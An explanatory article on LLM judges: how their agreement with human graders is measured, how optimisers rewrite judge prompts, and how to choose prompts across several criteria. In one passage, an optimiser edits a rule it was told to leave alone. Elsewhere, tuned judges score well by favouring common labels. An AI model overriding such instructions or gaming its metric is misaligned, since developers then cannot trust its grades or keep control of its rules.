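# Optimising an LLM judge's prompt for several criteria at once, and the reliability of model-based grading

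## What an LLM judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a fitting reply to the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade text, usually the output of another language model. It returns a score, a preference or a label. Its instructions, the *judge prompt*, are ordinary prose that names the qualities to grade (the *criteria*) and the scale. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, label data and steer the training of new models. They often want grades on several criteria at once, such as whether a summary reads well and whether its facts are right. Some use software to rewrite the judge prompt until the scores come closer to those of human graders.

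A rewritten prompt can improve an LLM judge a great deal and still leave it too poor for its job, so measuring the improvement doesn't establish whether the judge is good enough. Both assessments require a definition of agreement between the judge and people, and the common definitions can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Why models grade text at all

Simple code can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the answer with the key. This fails for open-ended text, because two good summaries of one article may not share a single sentence. Older automatic measures count overlaps instead of requiring an exact match. ROUGE, long the default for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) ranked summarisation systems by such measures and by expert scores. For coherence, the ranking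 from one common variant, ROUGE-L, was nearly unrelated to the experts' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Another variant reached 0.71 for factual consistency, but perhaps only because most of the systems copied much of their wording from the article.

Human grading of open-ended text is expensive. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses on five criteria and write a reason for each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average at 25 dollars an hour, or 5 dollars a pair. The 2,205 pairs in the dataset would therefore cost about 11,000 dollars, not counting any review of the work. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that grading 1,600 summaries with a model cost 3.20 dollars, and estimates that human grading costs 10 to 20 times more. That estimate looks far too low.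 Even the top of that range, 64 dollars, would buy only 12 seconds per summary at the 12 dollars an hour that Fabbri and colleagues paid crowd workers, which is hardly enough time to read the summary, let alone the article it summarises.

### Forms of judging

In the simplest form, the judge reads one text and scores it. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Five systems make 10 pairs per question, and 16 make 120. They add that scoring texts singly avoids this growth but can miss small differences, and that the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

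A judge can also answer yes or no to a specific check, such as whether a summary contains a factual inconsistency. The check may come from a *rubric*, a written description of the criteria and what earns each score. Some rubrics describe every score on the scale, while others list several criteria and give only a range of numbers (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*).

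Any of these forms can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found this useful for mathematics, where wrong answers often misled GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions in 14 of 20 trials, but failures fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had generated independently beforehand.

### The parts of a judge prompt

In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) studied the automatic rewriting of a short prompt that tells an LLM judge to grade summaries on four criteria in one request. Their *optimiser*, the program that rewrites the prompt, could change only one part of it.

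| Part | Content | Open to the optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a careful, calibrated evaluator" | No |
| Procedure | Consider every strength and flaw, then assign a value | No |
| Output format | One whole number from 1 to 5 for each criterion, in a layout that software can read, with no explanation | No |
| Criteria | Four lines, one per criterion, each with the instruction "Rate from 1 to 5" | Yes |
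| Material | The summary and its source article | No (it changes with each item) |

The optimiser could therefore change what the numbers on the scale mean, but not the scale itself. After one round of rewriting, for example, the line for consistency included the rule that a single major inconsistency brings the score down to 1. Darshan and Divekar kept the rest of the prompt fixed so that any change in agreement would come from the wording of the criteria rather than a new layout. Other optimisers also rewrite the role or the constraints.

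A prompt can start with more detail. The coherence prompt in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) grades only that criterion. It contains a definition of coherence and three numbered steps for the judge to follow, which the model itself drafted.

### SummEval, the human scores behind much of this research

To know whether a judge agrees with people, researchers need texts that people have already graded. For summaries they often turn to SummEval, the dataset that Fabbri and colleagues built from 100 news articles, each with summaries by 16 systems. Three experts, all of whom had written about summarisation, scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

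- *Fluency*: the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar and formatting.
- *Relevance*: whether the summary selects the important content, without redundancy or excess.
- *Coherence*: whether the sentences together form a well-organised whole.
- *Consistency*: whether the source article supports every statement in the summary.

The experts' scores, averaged over the systems, were about 4.7 for fluency and for consistency, 3.8 for relevance and 3.5 for coherence. Many summaries therefore tie at or near the top score of 5 on fluency and consistency, which leaves a judge few differences to rank.

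The human scores that a judge is compared with are themselves noisy. The experts' first scores reached an agreement of only 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.71 after they revisited the items on which they differed most. They could see one another's scores while doing so, so some of the rise may be convergence rather than independent confirmation. Five crowd workers also scored each summary, and their averages had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports that annotators who used the four SummEval criteria had close to zero agreement and struggled to tell the criteria apart.

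### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people and two LLM judges score the same five summaries. One judge always scores one point lower than the people do, and the other gives every summary a 3.

| Summary | Human score | Strict judge | Lazy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

*Spearman correlation* (ρ) compares only the order. One replaces each score by its rank, gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy, and correlates the two lists of ranks. Without ties, this comes down to

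ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The result runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The human scores in the table have the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. So do the strict judge's, and its correlation is a perfect 1. The lazy judge puts the summaries in no order at all, which leaves its correlation undefined.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one:

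MAE = (1/n) Σ |judge − human|.

The strict judge is off by 1 every time, for an MAE of 1. The lazy judge is off by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, for an MAE of 0.8, so it beats the strict judge without reading anything. Averaging the errors without taking their absolute values gives the *signed bias*, which is −1 for the strict judge. Because the strict judge also has a perfect correlation, adding one point to each of its scores would correct them.

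*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the judge and the human give exactly the same answer. The strict judge scores 0% and the lazy judge 40%.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect if each grader handed out the same mix of labels at random. Kappa exposes the lazy judge. Two of the five human scores are 3, so anyone who always answers 3 will match 40% of them, and κ is 0. The strict judge fares even worse at −0.25, because ordinary kappa treats scores as unrelated labels and gives no credit for a near miss. It suits yes/no checks and pairwise choices better. Say that people approve 90 of 100 summaries, a judge also approves 90, and the two agree on 86. An accuracy of 86% sounds strong. But chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9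 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and κ is only 0.22.

The choice of measure determines what an optimiser works towards. An optimiser that minimised MAE would choose the lazy judge over the strict one. This could happen on SummEval, where a judge that answered 5 for the consistency of every summary would have an MAE of about a third of a point. Darshan and Divekar accepted a rewritten prompt only if its MAE on a separate set of examples did not rise, but their main results are Spearman correlations. Their rule could have rejected a rewrite that ranked summaries better but scored them all a little lower. The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. Picking the best of ten drafts requires a correct order, but publishing every summary that scores 4 or more also requires the scores to be at the right level.

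### The first results, in 2023

Two studies from 2023 did much to establish the practice. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the summaries in SummEval one criterion at a time. GPT-4's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human scores, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L. Liu and colleagues also noticed that models nearly always answer in whole numbers, which produces many ties, so they replaced the single answer with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each. If a judge assigns a probability of 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the resulting score is 3.4.

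Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time, while random guessing would reach 50%. These figures are the source of the often-repeated claim that LLM judges match human preferences in more than 80% of cases. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4 still did about as well as a second person would, but the absolute level of agreement is much less impressive.

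The treatment of ties also complicates a more recent result. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes. The judge with the highest kappa matched people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Ties probably account for most of this gap, since the 85% excludes them. The paper attributes such gaps to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third, but 85% agreement with that chance level would give a kappa of about 0.77. The same formula gives 0.49 when applied to the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

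Later work has found that agreement varies widely with the task and the criterion. In the study by Norman and colleagues, one judge had a kappa of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.28 on another. Mikhailov and colleagues found similar variation between criteria.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is *reliable* if it gives the same answer when it grades the same text again, and *valid* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where reliability concerns random error and validity concerns systematic error. For example, a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would be perfectly reliable but have no validity.

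Real judges can come close to this. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, but its Spearman correlation with the average of nine human graders was just 0.26, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. The human graders agreed with one another almost perfectly, so inconsistency among them is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Stronger judges may well do better, but for any judge, averaging many runs removes random error and leaves systematic error unchanged. In the words of *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The audit also traces much of the variation between runs to the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's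 choice of words. A developer can therefore make a judge look more reliable by lowering the temperature, without making its grades more accurate.

Validity is harder to check. The usual evidence is agreement with human labels, but this is weak evidence if the people and the judge were grading different things. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how several papers used the fluency scores in SummEval. The experts had seen several summaries side by side and rated them from 1 to 5 using a short definition of fluency. One paper gave its judge its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked the judge either to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. Automatic prompt rewriting can cause the same kind of mismatch. After one round of rewriting, the relevance line in Darshan and Divekar's prompt told the judge to penalise unsupported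 claims, which the SummEval experts' instructions had placed under consistency.

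## How a judge's prompt is optimised automatically

The method changes only the judge's instructions, so it works with commercial models that a developer can't retrain. A person can also read and correct the resulting prompt. However, rewriting can shift the meaning of a criterion because the optimiser's only target is agreement with the human scores.

### The loop that the methods share

The documentation of MLflow, a software package for building AI applications, gives a starting prompt for a judge with a single criterion, politeness, in *GEPA Alignment Optimizer*. With this prompt, the judge evaluates whether a chatbot's response is polite and respectful, considering its tone, language and context. Optimising the prompt takes six steps.

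1. People label a set of responses as polite or impolite, ideally with a reason for each label. The developer divides these examples into a training set, a selection set and a held-out test set.
2. The judge labels a batch of training responses using the current prompt.
3. A second model proposes one or more rewrites, usually after reading some of the judge's mistakes.
4. The judge tries the rewrites on the selection set, and software compares its answers with the human labels.
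5. The best prompt or prompts go into the next round. Some methods add a *validation gate*, which rejects a rewrite that does worse than the prompt it would replace.
6. After the last round, the developer runs the winning prompt on the held-out set, which has played no part in writing or choosing it.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) mostly used 100 examples for training, 150 for selection and 150 for the final test. MLflow accepts as few as 10 labelled examples in total, which leaves almost none for selection and the final test.

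The computing costs little compared with the labelling. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, estimate that their optimiser makes about 8,000 model calls per grading task, at a total cost of 2 dollars with a small model. Mikhailov and colleagues paid more than 2 dollars for each labelled pair of responses.

Optimisers differ mainly in how they produce the rewrites and which ones they keep.

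### Critique and rewrite

The best-known family of optimisers includes ProTeGi (Pryzant and colleagues, 2023) and TextGrad (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). Both use terms from neural network training, where a gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the network's error. A *textual gradient* is instead a written critique that a model uses to change the prompt.

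*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure's four stages in detail. Suppose people gave a summary a 2 for consistency because it gets a date wrong, while the judge gave it a 4.

| Stage | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The task model, here the judge, applies the current prompt | It gives the summary a 4 |
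| Loss | A template or another model compares the answer with the human label | "Score given: 4. Correct score: 2." |
| Gradient | A critic model explains how the answer should change, and then how the prompt should | "The prompt does not say how much one wrong fact should cost." |
| Optimiser | An optimiser model rewrites the prompt | It adds: "A wrong date, name or number limits the score to 2." |

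The two questions in the gradient stage imitate the chain rule from calculus, which traces an error back through successive steps. The chain is short for a single judge, but TextGrad can also pass critiques back through systems in which several models exchange text. Because sentences can't be averaged, the software joins the critiques from different examples end to end.

The critic is typically a stronger model than the one that follows the prompt, according to *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025). In *Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (2025), for example, Cao, Driouich and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt of a GPT-3.5 judge. Their loop stopped once the prompt's score passed a threshold, or after ten rounds. But in their main experiment that score came from only three examples, so a mediocre prompt could pass the threshold by luck.

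A rewrite can also damage parts of the prompt that worked. To avoid this, *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) first has a model mark the passages that need editing.

### Do critiques behave like gradients?

Melcer and colleagues tested whether critiques work like gradients, in which case wrong labels should produce bad prompts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, puzzles about liars and arithmetic with invented operations. When they gave the critic false answers instead of correct ones, accuracy didn't drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Ten passes through the same training examples didn't lead to overfitting, and a model trained on consistently false answers failed to learn them. A single request for a better prompt, used in place of the separate stages, did significantly worse only on the liar puzzles, and only without a selection set.

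Their explanation is that the rewrites mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or not to give up early, which a critic can arrive at whether the labels are right or wrong. However, where the optimiser also used a selection set, five runs per setting gave each comparison only a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect.

Zhou and Cheng's results point in a similar direction. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improve its own prompts on mathematics, science, reading and instruction-following tasks. The model did 0.8 percentage points better on average when it saw no examples of its work before writing than when it saw random ones. Even when it saw none, the software still tested its proposals on examples. But showing the model only its failures gave the largest average gain of all nine strategies, 8 points, mostly because of one mathematics dataset.

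*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that critiques carry useful information. On a sentiment classification task, adding a critique improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points however many rewrites the optimiser sampled, although the confidence intervals overlapped each time. Critiques may therefore help even though the gradient analogy looks wrong, but a good part of the gain seems to come from testing many prompts and keeping the best.

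It's unclear how far this applies to judges. A model can often recognise a sound proof without help, so it may need only general advice. But how a particular group of graders distinguishes a 3 from a 4 can be learned only from their labels, so false labels would probably do more harm to a judge prompt. A developer can check by running the optimiser again on shuffled labels. If the gain is the same, it didn't come from information about the graders.

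### Mixing different kinds of error

Even when a judge grades on only one criterion, it can make mistakes that call for opposite corrections. It may be too generous with weak answers and too strict with good ones. A critic that reads both kinds of mistake together may produce a vague compromise, which Chu and colleagues call "rule dilution".

An alternative, CARO, starts from a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the grader gave each score to items with each true score. In one batch of teachers' comments on pupils' mathematics, the grader made 42 errors. In 25 of them, it gave a 1 to a comment that deserved a 0 because it counted phrases like "some understanding" as analysis. In 10 others, it gave a 2 instead of a 1. CARO produces a separate diagnosis and rule for each of the most frequent kinds of error, up to four per round. It also writes a version that combines the rules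 in order of priority, then tests the separate and combined versions as candidates.

On held-out answers from three educational datasets, CARO reached an average kappa of 0.56. The untuned prompt had 0.22, and GradeOpt, an earlier optimiser that mixes the errors, had 0.47. The comparison with GradeOpt doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because CARO also chooses its training examples and candidates differently.

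A comparison within CARO is more direct. The winning prompt came from a rule for a single kind of error in 93% of runs and from a combined version in 7%. But up to four single-error rules compete with each combined one, so a single-error rule would win about 80% of the time by chance (67% for yes/no grading, which has only two kinds of error). Chu and colleagues probably found a real advantage for single-error rules, but a smaller one than 93% suggests.

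### Evolving a population of prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that keeps a population of prompts. A method that keeps only one prompt can lose a good idea when it discards an otherwise poor rewrite. In each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt from the population and runs it on a small batch of examples. A model then reviews the outputs and proposes a new version of the prompt. If the new version looks promising on the batch, GEPA scores it on the full selection set and adds it to the population.

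The reflecting model reads written feedback as well as a score. *GEPA in depth*, part of the documentation for DSPy, a widely used prompt optimisation library, explains that the developer's scoring function should return both. For a judge, the feedback can be the reason an annotator gave for a label.

GEPA's other distinctive feature is how it picks parents. Always choosing the prompt with the best average would discard specialists. GEPA draws instead from a *Pareto front*, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate matches everywhere and beats somewhere. An illustration from the documentation of DeepEval, a testing tool, has five prompts and three examples:

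| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | No |
| A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | No |
| B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.68 | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Yes |

Prompt A has the same average score as B and a higher one than C, but D beats it on every example, so keeping A would add nothing to the search. B and C each have the highest score on one example. The three prompts on the front, B, C and D, are equally likely to become the next parent.

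This front tracks the best prompt for each example, so it would work the same way for a judge with one criterion or ten. The current software also offers a front over criteria. According to GEPA's *candidate selection* page, the `frontier_type` setting can track the best prompt for each example, for each objective, for both, or for each example-objective pair. The main function, `gepa.optimize`, uses examples by default, while the newer `optimize_anything` tracks both. A developer who wants a front over criteria must supply a separate score for each criterion and, with `gepa.optimize`, also change the setting.

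### Searching over the parts of a prompt

Other optimisers divide the prompt into parts and search over combinations of them. HPSS does this specifically for judges. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a genetic search over components such as the evaluation criteria, the scoring scale and the order of the parts. HPSS can therefore change the scoring scale, which Darshan and Divekar's optimiser could not.

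SPLICE, by Acharya and colleagues, treats a prompt as a sequence of blocks and lets the developer freeze some of them. A critic notes what works and what fails in each unfrozen block, and a second model proposes several edits. SPLICE scores the edited prompts on the selection set and keeps a few of the best. The full version also lets the parent prompts compete with the edited ones, and it can reserve a place for a candidate with a different parent so that the prompts it keeps aren't all variants of one idea.

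Freezing a block protects its wording but not its effect. Acharya and colleagues added several fixed rules to a prompt for classifying film reviews, one of which told the model to escalate any text that mentioned a film. Following that rule lowered accuracy, which the optimiser was trying to raise. When the optimiser could edit the rules, it sacrificed this one, even when instructed not to edit it. When the rules were frozen, the model's compliance still fell from 96.5% to 66.8%, because edits elsewhere in the prompt weakened the rule's effect. Similarly, if a judge's prompt contains a frozen definition of consistency, new instructions around it could lead the judge to apply it less.

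### Choosing worked examples

Adding graded examples that show the judge what people want can also improve a prompt, without any change to its instructions. DSPy's simplest tool for this, LabeledFewShot, inserts labelled examples into the prompt. MIPRO, a related optimiser, searches over instructions and examples together. Kleinkop and colleagues tried two methods of searching for the best set of examples. One adds, removes or swaps a single example at a time. The other models which sets tend to do well and tries similar ones.

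*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) applied LabeledFewShot to a judge for ChatInvent, an AI assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. Five experts had graded ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions on four criteria. The optimiser took eight worked examples from 20 of these questions, and the other ten were used to test the judge.

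### Measured gains on judges

Optimisation can also work for judges of images, but models get worse at reasoning about images when given more than five to ten at once, so a critic can't study many mistakes together. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by turning each image into a description. Its method, BLPO, optimises two prompts: an inner loop searches for the captioning prompt whose descriptions lead to the most useful rewrite of the judge prompt, and an outer loop then rewrites the judge prompt.

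| Study | Judge and task | Measure | Result of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Six models rating chatbot replies on five criteria | Spearman correlation, averaged over the criteria | From 0.555 to 0.674 |
| Kleinkop and colleagues | Two models rating shop chatbots | Mean absolute error | 8% to 44% lower, depending on the optimiser and judge |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B labelling images as safe or unsafe | Accuracy | From 67% to 82% |
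| Granqvist and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro grading a chemistry assistant on four criteria | Agreement, with half credit for near misses | From 0.80 to 0.86 |

These numbers aren't comparable with one another, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

For SPLICE, Acharya and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a public dataset of chatbot replies with human ratings. The improvement was large and held on average across six judge models of very different sizes. Sampling rewrites all at once, without critiques or further rounds, made the judges perform worse than they did with the handwritten prompt, with a correlation of 0.546 at best. The design partly explains this difference, because the one-shot method had to return one of its rewrites even if all were worse than the original, whereas the winning version of SPLICE could fall back on the original. A more serious problem is that all these correlations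 were measured on the same 400 examples used to select the prompts.

The design of PromptOps avoids this problem. Kleinkop and colleagues fed a judge 500 conversation turns one at a time, and the optimiser could learn only from turns the judge had already scored. The figures in the table come from streams in which the mix of human scores changed midway. In a first screening of 23 configurations, only two offered a competitive trade-off between error and cost for both judges, so a developer can't safely assume that the best optimiser for one judge will suit another.

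BLPO was usually the best of the methods that Pan and colleagues compared, but a judge could improve and still be poor. On a dataset of human preferences with a scale from 1 to 5, the Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, while guessing would reach about 20%.

The drug-discovery result is the most fragile. It rests on 40 grades, from ten questions and four criteria, so the rise in agreement from 0.80 to 0.86 amounts to five grades each moving one step closer to the human grade. The untuned judge's agreement was 0.80 on these ten questions, but its disagreements on all 30 imply about 0.93. That difference is about twice the reported gain. The ten questions may have been unusually hard, or the difference may arise because the larger comparison took a majority vote over three runs.

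### The best of many looks better than it is

An optimiser might test 20 rewrites of a judge's prompt that all agree with people on exactly 70% of texts in the long run. On a selection set of 50 examples, some will score higher and others lower by chance. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 82% on average. The optimiser will choose that rewrite and report a gain of 12 points, but on new texts the rewrite will go back to 70%. With 400 examples, the false gain shrinks to about 4 points. Real rewrites make many of the same errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't reverse it. The overestimate grows as the optimiser tries more rewrites or tests them on fewer examples.

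This creates a dilemma, because trying more candidates also helps. In a follow-up experiment on the liar puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found that choosing among five rewrites per round worked better than accepting each rewrite untested. Testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it did worse brought no significant benefit.

Zhou and Cheng measured how much scores on the selection set exaggerated prompts' gains in 45 optimisation runs, using tasks other than judging. On average, prompts gained 6.5 points on the selection set and 4.5 on the test set. In instruction following, a gain of 10.7 points on the selection set shrank to 2.9 on the test set. In graduate-level science, a gain of 4.9 points became a loss of 1.7. On the two mathematics datasets, gains were larger on the test set, so the difference must also reflect how hard each set happened to be.

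Chance could explain part of SPLICE's 0.12 gain on HelpSteer2, but hardly all of it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the selected prompt's score is biased upward. With 400 examples, chance moves a correlation of about 0.6 by roughly 0.03 in either direction, and averaging over five criteria should reduce this further. The best of several dozen equally good prompts might therefore gain a few hundredths by chance.

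Scoring the chosen prompt on a held-out set removes the exaggeration, as long as the set wasn't used to choose the prompt. If a developer tests ten finished prompts on it and keeps the best, it becomes another selection set.

### Learning the mix of labels instead of the criterion

A held-out set usually has the same mix of labels as the training set, so testing on it won't catch a prompt that merely favours the common labels.

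Melcer and colleagues traced how this can happen. In the liar puzzles, the correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but a model that answers "unknown" is usually wrong. During one run, a critique wrongly described a puzzle as having a definite solution. The next critique generalised this to all such puzzles, and the rewritten prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, since these puzzles always have definite answers. Although that claim is false, the instruction raised accuracy and was the most valuable part of one of the best prompts in the study.

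The same thing may happen to graders. One of the datasets that Chu and colleagues used has eleven yes/no checks on pupils' physics answers. On the ninth, optimisation raised accuracy from 15% to 90%, but kappa only moved from −0.04 to −0.02, so the optimised grader still agreed with people no more than chance would predict. It had apparently learned to give the common answer. In the drug-discovery study, the experts' majority vote contained no negative grades for relevance or for clarity of structure. A judge that approved everything would have scored very well on both, and neither the optimiser nor the test could have detected the fault.

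SPLICE's optimised prompt for HelpSteer2 is harder to interpret. It contains "default high" clauses, and before giving a 3, the judge must check whether it can name a specific claim that is both clearly wrong and central to the answer. If it can't, it must give at least a 4. Acharya and colleagues think this corrects a judge that was too strict, and they may be right. Since Spearman correlation compares only the order of scores, the clauses can improve it only by changing which replies get low scores or how many tie near the top. But if most human ratings are high, reserving low scores for obvious failures could also work on this dataset without being a good rule for others. Testing the prompt on replies with a different mix of ratings would help to distinguish these two explanations.

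Kleinkop and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own prompts. In some of their streams, items with low human scores came first, and then the mix changed abruptly. Before the change, a method that rewrites only the rubric had cut the error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge by 58% compared with the untuned prompt. Immediately after it, the judge's error was 12% higher than with the untuned prompt, and after further rounds of optimisation it was 25% lower. Worked examples gave a more stable reduction for the other judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, at about 40% both before and after the change. For GPT-5.4-nano, worked examples had cut the error by only about 10% before the change.

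## What counts as better when there are several criteria

An optimiser keeps a rewritten prompt if it scores higher than the previous one. A judge that grades summaries on four criteria has four scores, one for its agreement with people on each criterion, and a rewrite can raise two of them while lowering the others. Studies of judges mostly average the scores. That gives every criterion the same importance, which may not suit what the judge is used for.

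In symbols, a prompt p has a vector of agreement scores,

a(p) = (a₁(p), a₂(p), …, aₘ(p)),

where m is the number of criteria and aᵢ(p) is the agreement on criterion i, such as the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Any two numbers have a natural order, but two vectors may not. Nobody can say whether (0.40, 0.20) is better than (0.30, 0.30) without a rule for comparing them.

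### Conflicts in the text and conflicts in the judge

Most research on this problem studies prompts that tell a model to write something, where the criteria themselves can conflict. In *MOPO*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2024) give the example of medical information, which may lose accuracy when a model simplifies it. In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) had a small model rewrite modern English in Shakespeare's style while preserving the content and sounding positive. One output replaced "crimes" with "good deeds", which made the sentence more cheerful but changed its meaning. Better prompts can reduce such a conflict but can't remove it, because it is part of the task.

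In principle, a judge can agree more closely with people on one criterion without agreeing less on another. If a summary is short but misses the main point, a good judge gives it a high score for concision and a low one for relevance, as people would. Noise in the human labels limits agreement on each criterion, but it doesn't force a trade-off between them.

A judge's criteria conflict in practice because they share a prompt, a tuning budget and a single model. A paragraph added to the prompt for fluency may change how the model applies the line on relevance. Labels and model calls used for one criterion aren't available for the others. The model also has to attend to all the instructions at once.

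Someone who wants a text that is both simple and precise has to decide how much of each to give up. The developer of a judge can sometimes avoid this decision by giving each criterion its own prompt and its own request. The developer can then pick the best prompt for each criterion without comparing vectors of scores, though this requires more model calls. Even then, the developer has to weigh the benefit of longer instructions against their cost, because the judge processes them again with every text.

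### Three rules for choosing one prompt

Suppose an optimiser has produced four prompts for a judge with two criteria.

| Prompt | Relevance | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.265 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.295 |

The simplest rule is a weighted average,

S(p) = w₁a₁(p) + … + wₘaₘ(p), with weights that add up to 1.

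Researchers call this *scalarisation*, because it turns a vector into a single number, or scalar. With equal weights, A and B tie. A wins if relevance gets any extra weight, and B wins if consistency does. D beats A on consistency and B on relevance, but either A or B has a higher average than D whatever the weights. A developer who searches with a weighted average will therefore miss some reasonable compromises, and has to choose the weights before knowing which compromises exist.

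Another rule picks one main criterion and sets a minimum level, τ, for each of the others:

maximise a₁(p), subject to aⱼ(p) ≥ τⱼ for every other criterion j.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, call the winner the *best feasible prompt*. If relevance matters most and consistency must reach at least 0.25, the best feasible prompt is D. With a minimum of 0.30 it is B, and with a minimum of 0.35 no prompt qualifies. Li and colleagues assume that at least one prompt always qualifies, but for a judge it would be useful to find that none does, because an average produces a winner even when every prompt is too poor to use.

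The last rule doesn't pick a winner at all. A prompt p *dominates* a prompt q if

aᵢ(p) ≥ aᵢ(q) for every criterion i, and aᵢ(p) > aᵢ(q) for at least one.

B dominates C, so nobody who cares only about these two criteria has a reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, and together they form the Pareto front, which here is over criteria instead of examples. A person still has to choose among the three, but they can see what is attainable before deciding, which is an advantage over fixing the weights in advance.

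Fronts also become less useful as the number of criteria grows. Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pareto Prompt Optimization* that dominance becomes rare when there are many objectives. If two prompts differ at random and independently on each criterion, the chance that one dominates the other is one in two with two criteria, one in eight with four, and about one in 500 with ten. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, so the decline should be slower. But with ten criteria and noisy labels, a front may still contain nearly every prompt the optimiser has tried.

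### Hypervolume

To compare two fronts, or to check whether a front is growing, researchers often use the *hypervolume*. With two criteria, each prompt covers the rectangle between its scores and a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. In general, for a set of prompts S and a reference point r,

H(S) = the volume of all points q such that r ≤ q ≤ a(p) for some p in S,

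where the inequalities must hold on every criterion.

With the origin as the reference point, A covers an area of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and B covers 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. They overlap by 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so together they cover 0.11. C adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. D adds a corner of 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002.

The result depends on the reference point. B's rectangle is larger than A's when measured from the origin, but from (0.20, 0), A covers 0.04 and B only 0.03. Zhao and colleagues object to hypervolume partly for this reason. They also point out in their slides that rescaling a measure non-linearly changes the hypervolume, but doesn't change dominance if it preserves the order.

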